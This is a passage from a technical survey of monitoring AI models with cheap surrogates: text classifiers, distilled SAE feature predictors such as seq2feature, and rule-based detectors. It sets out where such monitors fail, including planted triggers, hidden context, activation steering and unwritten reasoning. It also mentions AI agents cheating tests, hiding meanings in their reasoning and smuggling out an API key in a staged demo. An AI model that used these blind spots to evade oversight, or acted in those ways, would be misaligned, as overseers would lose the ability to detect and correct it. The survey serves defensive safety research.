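Counting words predicts the user attributes about as well as reading activations does. But the conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, and the text classifier's accuracy fell to 76–90% when Garg trained it on conversations from another model. In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but the simple classifier doesn't compute which discs each move flips, while the model does. In the translation test, a text classifier trained on statements about numbers learns wording that is useless for judging Spanish, but the probe can use what the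 model has learned. A larger text classifier with its own knowledge of Spanish might close that gap, but it would need more compute. An operator could run Garg's comparison before building anything, since high accuracy from text alone on realistic traffic suggests that a small surrogate may be enough.

### Not knowing the weights

Even a surrogate with plenty of computing power has to learn about the host from examples. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate this kind of ignorance from poor judgement. Their monitor reads a model's prompt and written reasoning and predicts some property of its output, for instance whether code cheats on its tests. It can fail because it misjudges what this model will do after such reasoning (the information gap), or because it misjudges whether a given output has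 the property (elicitation error). Its accuracy differs from that of an ideal monitor by at most

√(2ε), where ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

and both errors are average KL divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The bound is loose. With ε = 0.02 it allows a gap of 20 percentage points, and guaranteeing a gap of one point requires ε = 0.00005.

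If the model monitors itself, there is no information gap. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide meanings in its reasoning is best monitored by itself. They expect elicitation error to matter more than the information gap for current models, which are poor at hiding meanings.

Their theory isn't about surrogates for readouts, but a similar split applies. A surrogate learns about θ only through the readout's recorded results, and the text contains no sign that θ has changed. If the operator retrains the coding agent and "sharing credentials" begins to respond to different calls, the surrogate will keep giving the old answers. A host with a planted trigger is harder still, because unless the trigger phrase appears in the recorded examples, nothing in them shows that this host treats it differently from any other phrase.

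### When the text is not enough

The determinism argument holds only if the surrogate reads everything the host read. Suppose a hidden system prompt approves a server for backups in half of all sessions and forbids its use in the other half. The tool call is the same in every session, but "sharing credentials" is active only when the server is forbidden. A surrogate that reads only the call will be right half of the time, however large it is. The host's activations at the call can still reflect the system prompt. Giving the surrogate the full context removes the problem, but a provider may withhold system prompts, retrieved documents or reasoning from an outside operator.

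Someone can also change the activations directly, as researchers sometimes do when they steer a model by adding a vector partway through its layers. H then no longer equals F(x, θ). Oldfield and colleagues confirmed that monitors that read activations can detect such a vector even when the text contains no clue to it. A text surrogate can respond only if the vector changes what the host then writes.

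Reasoning that a model never writes down is a less clear-cut exception. Some experimental models pass vectors back to themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. If this process involves no randomness, the vectors follow from the prompt and the weights, so strictly speaking no information is missing. But the surrogate then has to compute the host's intermediate results itself, which written reasoning would have supplied. If the model makes random choices along the way and keeps no record of them, the surrogate cannot recover them from the text, however much computation it uses.

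### From disagreement to error

Suppose an operator knows how often a readout is wrong and how often a surrogate disagrees with it. Let Y be the truth, R the readout's verdict and S the surrogate's. Whenever S differs from Y, either R differs from Y or S differs from R, since otherwise all three would be equal. Therefore

P(S ≠ Y) ≤ P(R ≠ Y) + P(S ≠ R)

If the readout is wrong on 2% of cases and the surrogate disagrees with it on 3%, the surrogate is wrong on at most 5%. For yes-or-no verdicts, an exact version follows, because a surrogate that disagrees with a wrong readout must be right:

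P(S ≠ Y) = P(R ≠ Y) + P(S ≠ R) − 2 P(R ≠ Y and S ≠ R)

The ten tool calls in the earlier table show both extremes. The probe was wrong on two of them. Copy A disagreed with the probe once, on a call the probe got right, so it made three errors, the most the bound allows. Copy B disagreed twice, both times where the probe was wrong, so it made 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 errors, although the bound allows four.

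The bound holds regardless of how the surrogate works, as long as both rates are measured on the same kind of traffic. A disagreement rate measured on ordinary coding sessions provides no guarantee for sessions in which someone is trying to steal passwords.

### Rare flags

For rare events the bound can be true and useless. With a perfect readout that flags 0.1% of tool calls, it guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1% for a surrogate that never fires and so misses every leak. The same inequality applied to harmful calls alone is more informative:

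surrogate's miss rate ≤ readout's miss rate + disagreement rate on harmful calls

For the surrogate that never fires, the last term is 100%.

Suppose a surrogate has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, both measured against the readout's flags, and the readout flags 1,000 out of a million calls.

| | Never fires | 90% recall, 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Readout's flags reproduced | 0 | 900 |
| Readout's flags missed | 1,000 | 100 |
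| False alarms | 0 | 99,900 |
| Agreement with the readout | 99.9% | 90.0% |

The second surrogate has the lower agreement, but it is the only one that flags anything. It is still a poor alarm, since fewer than 1% of its 100,800 flags match the readout's. For half of its flags to match at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. It could serve as the first stage of a two-stage monitor, sending about 10% of calls to the real readout and missing a tenth of the readout's flags.

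Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 calls contains about ten that the readout flags. If the surrogate catches nine of them, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. An operator therefore needs to collect flagged calls deliberately to measure recall, and needs a large sample of ordinary traffic to measure the FPR.

### A transcoder that memorises

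A surrogate for a component can match it on nearly all the training data and still work differently inside. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a transcoder for a function simple enough to check by hand. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i) = |x_i|

In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learns to predict y from x, with a penalty that roughly counts its active features. It finds the right solution almost exactly, with one feature for each input's positive side and one for its negative side.

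Olah then makes 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated point, p, has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learns an extra feature:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. At the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the feature's value is 1 and it outputs p, which is the correct answer. The original has no such mechanism and treats p like any other input. The sparsity penalty still favours memorising, because the correct solution uses three active features at p and the memorised one uses only one. The three ordinary features shift so that they no longer respond at p.

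The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the third number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original's third output drops to 0.9 and the others stay at 1. The memorised feature's value also drops to 0.9, but this lowers all three of its outputs. Unless other features make up the difference, the transcoder's other two outputs are now too low.

Such features need both the repetition and the sparsity penalty to form, and Olah found that the product of the two strengths determined whether they did. Real logs also contain a lot of repeated text, such as licences, standard system prompts and an agent's hourly tool calls. A transcoder trained on these logs could memorise that text in the same way, and doing so would raise its score on a test set drawn from the same logs.

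Olah's proposed repair, Jacobian matching, compares how the two networks respond to small changes. The Jacobian J is the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. At p, for the first three numbers, the two tables are

original: (1 0 0), (0 1 0), (0 0 1)

memorised feature: (1 1 1), (1 1 1), (1 1 1)

Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians, ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖², which is 6 here. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take a great deal of computation, but penalising ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² for a random vector v takes little and gives the same result on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate.

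The repair has limits. The transcoder can artificially improve the match by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian but are barely active, so they largely escape the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Real networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons, which adds small effects to the original's Jacobian that aren't worth copying. The method also needs the original's derivatives, which an operator with only text and recorded scores doesn't have. Olah presents all this as a preliminary note to be read with low confidence.

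### Two steps collapsed into one

The mismatch can survive a test on every possible input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It answers one question: do a and b differ, and do c and d differ as well? The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

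Either e or f is 1 if the first pair differs, and either g or h is 1 if the second pair does. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0. If both do, the sum is 2 and i is 1.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features never fired. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote directly to the outputs of both layers. Four others handled the inputs where a pair matches. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer, which reads that layer's own input, learned the real second step.

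The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A common version penalizes each active feature by the combined length of everything it writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers gets a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, while two separate features of strength 1 get a total penalty of 2.

Setting e and f to 0 between the layers would expose the difference. On an input where both pairs differ, this changes the original's answer from 1 to 0, but the transcoder's stays at 1 because its active features read only a, b, c and d. A safety monitor that relied on such a transcoder could report the right final output but miss an intermediate step, such as the host classifying a password as someone else's.

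The two toy models show that these failures are possible and which training conditions encourage them, but not how common the failures are. Eight features are enough for a lookup table over 16 inputs, but a table for ordinary language might need so many that learning the real steps would be more efficient. The 2026 paper reports preliminary signs of similar discrepancies in real language models. Tests that replace layers of trained models measure more directly how much a substitute gets wrong.

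## A feature dictionary distilled into a text-only classifier

The most direct test of a text-only surrogate so far comes from seq2feature, a 5.3 MB program released in 2026 that reads a short stretch of text and predicts which features of an SAE would fire on it. The SAE covers layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a real language model rather than a toy one, and running the two together takes about 18 GB. One developer built seq2feature without funding during a 30-hour project course at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, and ran about 300 experiments.

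### Labels from spans of text

An SAE gives feature values for every token, but Gemma and a small student may split the same text into different tokens. The developer therefore labelled spans of several tokens. Gemma processed the text once, the SAE turned its layer-20 activations into features, and a program pooled all the features that fired anywhere in a span. The student was trained to predict from the span's text which features had fired and how strongly. Once the labels existed, training required neither Gemma nor the SAE.

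Pooling discards token positions, so a label for the coding agent's tool call would record that "sharing credentials" fired somewhere in the span, but not at which token. The student also receives only the span as input, so it misses any earlier instruction that Gemma's activations reflect.

The student learned 2,048 features, probably about an eighth of the SAE's dictionary. The developer puts the SAE's size at a few hundred megabytes, which is consistent with about 16,000 features. An older language model had named these features, and for $0.80 the developer had a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rename them. Feature 75, which fired on words such as "frozen", "chilled" and "ice", became "Cold, chilled, or frozen states and temperatures". A program then checked each name on new sentences. As expected, feature 75 fired on a sentence about a glacier and not on one about signing a contract.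 Only 874 of 2,045 names passed this check. The student never uses the names, so bad ones don't affect its scores, but an operator reads them and would be misled by a bad name even if the student predicted the feature perfectly.

The developer trained the student on 4,200 documents: 1,200 web pages, 900 code files, 900 examples of written reasoning, 600 mathematics problems and 600 chats. The developer had started with web pages alone, but they contained little code and didn't resemble an agent's output. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google DeepMind's SAEs, says each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. If the student's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it was trained on about a thousandth of the lower figure.

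### Word pairs, a small transformer and one-byte weights

For each token, seq2feature looks up a vector for the token itself, one for the pair it forms with the previous token, and one for its position. It combines these and passes the result to a transformer with 1.5 million parameters. A final layer scores all 2,048 features.

Pairs help because "private key" and "arrow key" mean different things, but there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 100 million pairs. The program therefore keeps a table with a fixed number of rows, M, and picks a row by hashing:

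row = hash(previous token, current token) mod M

The hash function maps each pair to a large, arbitrary but fixed number, and the remainder after dividing that number by M is the pair's row. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row, so training has to find one vector that works for both. At first, hashed tables with a small transformer did no better than counting words. They did better after the developer tuned the transformer and its training.

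The first version to reach 0.95 on the project's main score took up 92 MB. A purpose-built tokenizer reduced this to 59 MB, and replacing each large table with the product of two smaller ones reduced it to 21 MB. These steps lowered the score slightly, but training on soft targets brought it back to 0.956. The last step was int8 compression, which stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 multiplied by a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24 and reads back as 0.24. Using one byte per weight instead of four reduced the size to its final 5.3 MB, with no measurable loss. Using half a byte reduced it further to 2.65 MB, but lowered the score to 0.936.

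At one byte per weight, 5.3 MB holds about 5.3 million weights, so the lookup tables probably take up more of the file than the transformer does.

### Five correct features out of 138

The main score was top-5 agreement, calculated by taking the five features the student scores highest on a span and finding the share of them that fired in the SAE. The developer also measured per-feature detection, which is whether the student correctly predicts if a given feature fired on a given span.

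| Predictor | Size | Top-5 agreement | Per-feature detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | – | 0.07 | 50% |
| Ready-made text-embedding model | 33 MB | 0.23 | 55% |
| Always the five commonest features | – | 0.30 | – |
| Bag-of-words | 34 MB | 0.84 | 75% |
| seq2feature | 5.3 MB | 0.956 | 90% |
| seq2feature on legal and medical text | 5.3 MB | 0.94 | 75% |

A bag-of-words model counts the words in a span, ignores their order, and learns a weight for each word and feature. The embedding model was not trained on the SAE's output.

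The score of 0.956 covers only the student's top five features, so it doesn't show that the student is close to a full copy of the SAE. About 138 of the 2,048 features (6.7%) fire on a typical span, which explains the score for random labels. A student that named five of them correctly and missed the other 133 would get a perfect score with a recall of 3.6%. Those five can also be features that are common or that follow from a particular word. In the coding agent's tool call, features for brackets, file names and web addresses could fill the top five every time, and the score would be the same whether or not the student ever predicted "sharing credentials".

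The student has to use the text to reach 0.956 top-5 agreement, because always naming the five most common of seq2feature's targets scores only 0.30. Even those five therefore fire on about 30% of spans on average. A high score would be easy if the set included several features that fire almost constantly, as some SAE features do. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many features fire very often and that these often reflect something meaningful in the model. The score's flaw is that the student can do well without predicting the difficult features.

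It is harder to score well on per-feature detection this way, because each feature is tested separately. Random guessing gets 50%, which suggests that each feature fired in half of its test spans. Real spans are less balanced. If seq2feature is as likely to miss an active feature as to flag an inactive one, it would flag 124 of a span's 138 active features and another 191 that didn't fire, so about 39% of its flags would be correct. For a feature that fires on one call in a thousand, that share would be much lower, by the same arithmetic as in the previous section.

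Strength is where the copy is weakest. The developer compared the student's predicted feature strengths, s, with the SAE's, r, by their cosine:

cos = (s·r) / (‖s‖ ‖r‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two lists of numbers are proportional, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Seq2feature's cosine was 0.54. Even after the best rescaling, a prediction with that cosine accounts for only 29% (0.54²) of the squared length of the SAE's vector. The SAE's five strongest features hold 16% of the total strength on a span, so most of the readout lies outside the top five. An operator who wanted an alert only when "sharing credentials" fired strongly couldn't rely on Seq2feature's numbers.

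A by-product of the project gives a rough indication of whether the predicted features change at the same points in the text as the SAE's own features. The developer measured how much the predicted features changed from one token to the next and marked the largest jumps. In a sentence describing steps in a data-cleaning script, the jumps fell at the boundaries between steps. Over the held-out spans, however, only 24.7% of the strongest jumps coincided with a change in the SAE's features, against 13.2% by chance. A simple program that marks words like "and" also beats chance.

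### Text unlike the training data

The fall on legal and medical text is more worrying than it looks because guessing gets 50%, so the student's margin over guessing shrank from 40 points to 25. Top-5 agreement barely changed, because features for grammar and sentence structure fire on contracts and medical abstracts much as they do on chats. An operator who tracked only top-5 agreement would get almost no warning that the student had otherwise deteriorated.

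The developer also tried some odd inputs by hand, with a confidence score for each predicted feature. For a Japanese sentence about a cat looking out of a window, the student predicted "Python class attributes" and "Python keywords". For the opening moves of a chess game, it predicted mathematical expressions and the numbers 5 and 6. For a message containing a phone number and a US social security number, it predicted contact by phone and "numerical sequences in addresses/dates". The developer counted this last result as a success, but an operator reading those feature names would not learn that the message contained a private number.

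According to the developer, seq2feature "fails legibly" on unfamiliar text, meaning that its confidence drops. It dropped to about 2 on the Japanese sentence, compared with about 4 on familiar text. But the top score on the chess moves was 3.4, the same as on the digits in the social security number, so no single cut-off would reject the chess moves and keep the digits.

Given a threat to find where someone lives and hurt them, the student predicted the features for location, finding information and the future tense, with confidence as high as 4.1. It may have copied the SAE correctly here, since the sentence does mention a location, a search and the future. But none of the 2,048 features stood for harm, so even a flawless copy would have missed the threat. To fix this, someone has to find harm-related features in the SAE, check their names, and collect enough text on which they fire.

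In a staged demonstration, one AI agent tried to smuggle out an API key (a password that software uses) while working with another. Seq2feature scored each message, taking less than 150 milliseconds on average for hundreds of tokens. When a chosen feature fired, the software paused the exchange and called a much more capable model to investigate. This is a two-stage monitor with a text surrogate as its first stage. Nobody has measured how much harm seq2feature catches. The developer ran no safety benchmark, and one staged leak is not enough to estimate recall or a false positive rate.

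### How much of a feature is wording

The bag-of-words result may be the most useful one in the project. Counting words achieves 87% of seq2feature's improvement over random labels in top-5 agreement, and about 63% in per-feature detection. On ordinary text, much of this SAE's output can therefore be predicted from which words are present, without using their order.

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) offers an explanation. Some short sequences of words occur more than a million times as often as others, and an SAE can reduce its average reconstruction error most by using features for the common ones. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in a public SAE for GPT-2, 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. A table of word pairs is therefore a natural basis for a student. They also found that a minority of features in layer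 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and on inspection these features had more interesting meanings. An operator would want these features most, but word counts should help least with them.

Newer models show something similar. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 random features from a dictionary of 65,536 for Qwen3.5-9B and examined ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a stable meaning and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. Only 17.2% of the features passed.

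Words and meanings usually go together, so a feature that responds to words can seem to respond to meaning. Changing the wording shows which one it responds to. Wang and colleagues tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a model drops one plan and tries another. Models often write "wait" when they backtrack, but the word also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance". With the cue words removed, two kinds of ordinary SAE each detected under 5% of the cases. An SAE that encodes the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%, and twice as many of its features passed the test for meaning.

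A word-counting student could copy an ordinary backtracking feature almost perfectly, but both would miss any backtracking that avoids the usual words. A dictionary trained on chunks would be a better teacher, though probably harder to copy, since less of it depends on particular words.

The SAE that seq2feature copies seems to hold safety-relevant information beyond word counts. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* tests SAE features from several layers, including layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. Classifiers over these features often beat a weighted bag-of-words trained on the same examples, and middle layers generally did best. A surrogate aimed at safety would need to preserve that advantage. Seq2feature's scores don't measure whether it would, because its targets left out harm and its test data had no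 harm labels.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) also tried to predict features from text, with mostly negative results. It gives a large language model the text and a written explanation of a transcoder feature, and has the model predict how strongly the feature fires. These predictions replace the transcoder's encoder while the host runs. This is a stricter test than top-5 agreement, because errors in features of any rank can disturb the host's output. A written explanation also leaves out much of what a feature responds to. In seq2feature's tests, the embedding model, which never saw the SAE's output, did worse than always naming the most common features. A student appears to learn far more from recorded examples of a feature firing than from the feature's name, especially when more than half of the names fail a simple check.

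### Students that fall short of their teachers

Seq2feature's mixed record fits what researchers have found elsewhere. On their harder image task, Stanton and colleagues couldn't get a student to agree with its teacher on more than about 86% of test images, whatever they changed. Making the student larger hardly helped. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it trained on, and agreement fell to 60% when those images were most heavily distorted. Agreement approached 100% only when they started the student close to the teacher's trained weights. A text surrogate can't start close to an SAE's weights because its architecture is completely different.

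Student size made little difference to seq2feature either, at least on its main score. The 92 MB version reached 0.953 and the 5.3 MB version 0.956, and deeper or wider transformers brought no improvement. A tiny model may be enough, or top-5 agreement may be too easy a test to show what a larger one would add. Size can also matter relative to the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a "capacity gap" in language models, where making the teacher too capable eventually makes the student worse. Gemma has about 1,700 times as many parameters as seq2feature, but the student is copying only 2,048 outputs from one layer, not Gemma's whole ability to write.

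Training the classifier on more text would be easy to try, since the SAE supplies the labels without human work. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when training data is scarce, students that agree more with their teachers also gain more from distillation, although agreement always stayed below 100%. The teacher must also suit the task. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, distilling from a large language model that had not been trained on the relevant task could lower a student's performance by as much as 40%.

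In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested how much of a student's agreement with its teacher comes from the teacher. They trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two controls, a network trained without the teacher and one trained with a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability. In one image test, students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of cases, and the network trained without it disagreed on 15.3%. The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate students, which suggests that part of the benefit of distillation comes from discouraging overconfidence rather than from information from the teacher.

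The teacher sometimes made a clear difference. When it fitted its training data less tightly, disagreement fell to 13.6%, compared with 19.6% for the network trained without it. But agreement rose much more on the teacher's mistakes, by about 12 percentage points, than on its correct answers. This is partly expected, because competent networks already agree on most correct answers and have more room to converge on wrong ones. It is still a problem for a monitor, because if "sharing credentials" wrongly fires on harmless uses of the word "token", a student may learn that error more thoroughly than the rest of the feature.

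*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation itself distorts uncertainty, so a student can have high confidence where its teacher did not. Because the student's scores can differ from the SAE's feature values in this way, a threshold tuned on those values should be checked again before it is used with the student.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, treats distillation as a "lossy projection": training and testing compare a few outputs of the two models and leave everything else free to differ. The remedy is to measure each ability that matters on cases chosen to test it:

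loss for ability c = average over cases x in D_c of d(T(x), S(x))

T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's behaviour on case x with respect to ability c, and d measures the difference between them. D_c contains cases where the ability matters rather than typical cases. Wang cites tests of compressed code models in which up to 62% of behaviour differed from the teacher's in ways that accuracy scores did not show. For "sharing credentials", D_c would need real leaks, leaks in unusual wording, and harmless calls full of words like "password". Top-5 agreement is measured on ordinary documents, which contain almost none of these cases.

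Seq2feature also lacks the control that Stanton and colleagues recommend, a second student trained on a different teacher. In their image tests, such students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. A similar experiment here could run the same SAE on a retrained copy of Gemma, train a second student on the results, and score both students against the original readout. If they did equally well, the 0.956 would mostly reflect what any model would compute from the text, and very little that is specific to this host.

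## Rules in place of readouts

An operator can read a written rule to see why a monitor reported "sharing credentials", which isn't possible by looking at the weights of a small transformer like seq2feature. The operator can also change one line of the rule after a false alarm. Predictive rules, like the text rules described earlier, predict an internal feature from text without running the host. Combining rules use AND, OR and NOT to join properties already read from the activations, so they still need the host.

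### Trigger words and their contexts

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for automatically writing rules that predict the activation of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. The program starts with passages on which a neuron fires strongly. In each passage, it finds the token with the highest activation and adds back the preceding tokens one at a time until the neuron reaches half its original activation, which discards most of the passage. It then masks each remaining token in turn to find which ones matter. A small language model generates substitutes for those tokens, and the program keeps every variant that still produces at least half of the activation. Finally, it merges the variants into a graph that leads from each trigger token back through the required context, with wildcards where any token will do.

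One neuron's graph, for instance, has the trigger "except" with words such as "everyone" before it. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, a program checks whether each token is a trigger and, if so, compares the preceding tokens with the graph.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest GPU. They compared each graph with a simpler table that lists only the tokens that had ever activated that neuron. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and F1 combines it with recall.

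| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token table F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract ideas, in more wordings and after longer contexts, so ten training passages miss much of what activates them. This is a problem for safety monitoring, which tends to rely on middle layers rather than the first one. The test was also relatively easy, because the model's design encourages each neuron to have a single meaning and the test passages came from the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. The scores therefore don't measure how often a graph would raise a false alarm on ordinary text.

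### Descriptions that predict activations

A description in words can cover an idea without listing every token that expresses it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron from passages that activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description and some text to predict the neuron's activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

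Even the best descriptions of neurons were weak rules for predicting when those neurons fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, treating each as a yes-or-no prediction. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 descriptions, higher scores were not associated with higher F1.

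The reason is that each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If 1% of passages contain "2001", at least one of the five will contain it about 5% of the time.

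In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 as the predictor with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task. Given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines" and the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", the model predicts the neuron's activation on each token. They also generated many candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations. For one neuron, a description listing word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01. On a sample of neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and human-written ones 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in the activations. Most of the test passages were again ones that strongly activated the neuron.

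Writing the descriptions is fairly cheap, at about 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, reported a price of $1,300 for explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. But using the descriptions as a runtime surrogate saves an operator no computation. Choi and colleagues' predictor is the same size as the host it describes, so predicting one neuron from text takes about as much computation as running the host and reading all of its neurons exactly. Transluce, which published that work, has a newer predictor, updated in December 2025, that also has 8 billion parameters. These models are still useful for checking whether a feature's name fits.

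### Rules with exceptions

Descriptions and graphs both start from text on which a neuron fires, so they can easily miss the conditions that stop it from firing. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the host's weights instead. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads of GPT-2 small. (A head is one of several units that make up an attention sublayer.) For each output feature u they used two scores:

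value(k) = how strongly input feature k pushes u up or down

attention(q, k) = how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k

If the value score and the attention score are both positive, the weights imply the rule that feature u is active when the current token has feature q and an earlier token has feature k. For example, one feature in the first layer follows the rule "If ... then", with a value score of 0.139 for "If" and an attention score of 0.132 between "then" and "If".

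A dictionary of 24,576 input features allows about 600 million pairs, so the method keeps only the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 that attend to it most. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by their weights or by how much each one affects u on a small set of examples. The final description of u is a list of such rules, any one of which can activate it.

The same scores also show exceptions to the rules. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, and "twitter" takes some of it away from "://". The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so if the two tokens split the attention evenly, the push towards the feature falls from 0.119 to 0.056. Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for over a quarter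 of features in the first layer, and for more in later layers. Adding a word that causes an exception to real examples lowered the feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. They also found a few features that follow counting rules, such as one that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

About 100 "If ... then" rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though the match was worse in later layers. The rules had to predict only whether a feature was active, and the test compared the feature's strongest examples with random inactive ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision, because a random passage rarely resembles one that activates the feature. The test would therefore rarely include near misses, such as a call that sends a password to an approved vault.

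These rules work on text alone only in the first layer, where each input corresponds to a token. In later layers the inputs are features, so the operator must either read them from the host or replace each feature with its own set of rules. The rules also become hard to read when there are many of them. An operator who monitors forty features with 100 rules each has 4,000 rules to check, and most of them won't look like statements about safety. A bag-of-words model like the one tested against seq2feature is easier to train but no easier to read.

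### Joining elements read from activations

Rules that combine detector outputs can be much shorter, because a detector has already done the difficult part. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) calls its building blocks cognitive elements. The 23 elements include instructions to the user, such as clicking a link or sending money; tasks, such as creating content; behaviours, such as making a threat or posing as a human; and topics, such as taxation.

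GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples for each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. The host then receives an instruction like "Think about making threats while revising the following", and a program records the host's activations as it writes the revision. This produced better detectors than having the host only read the sentences. The recorded activations are the outputs of the attention sublayers in about fourteen middle and later layers. Detectors using these outputs had an average recall of 95.5%, against 82.3% for detectors using activations from the MLPs.

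A small recurrent network, which processes the activations in segments of five tokens, learns to output a probability for every element. Each training example has only one element as its label, but the network can still detect several at once. In the tests, 54% of the malicious conversations it detected contained tokens with more than one active element. When an element's probability passes its threshold, the program records it as present, and in the experiments it stayed on record for the rest of the conversation. The rules check this record:

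| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content AND (telling the user to click OR telling the user to provide information OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (an attack on a database) | writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |
| Tax scam | threatening AND taxation |

When a rule fires, the program can stop the model, replace its reply or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

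In an invented example of the tax rule, a scammer has the host pose as a tax officer. Both thresholds are 0.5.

| What the host writes | Taxation | Threatening | On record | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting and a badge number | 0.10 | 0.05 | nothing | no |
| A claim that the person owes back taxes | 0.93 | 0.12 | taxation | no |
| A question about the person's address | 0.20 | 0.08 | taxation | no |
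| A warning that officers will arrest them today | 0.20 | 0.90 | both | yes |

When the alarm goes off, the operator can see which elements fired and on which words. To adjust the rule's sensitivity, the operator can use a continuous score, the geometric mean of the required elements' probabilities. Here it is √(0.93 × 0.90), or about 0.91. One missing element is enough to keep the score low. If the threat's probability were 0.05, the score would be 0.22, while the ordinary average would still be 0.49.

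The record can also cause false alarms. If a user asks for tax advice and later asks for a threatening line for a villain in a story, the record contains both elements and the rule fires. A shorter window would avoid this but could miss a scam that develops slowly.

### False alarms, languages and hosts

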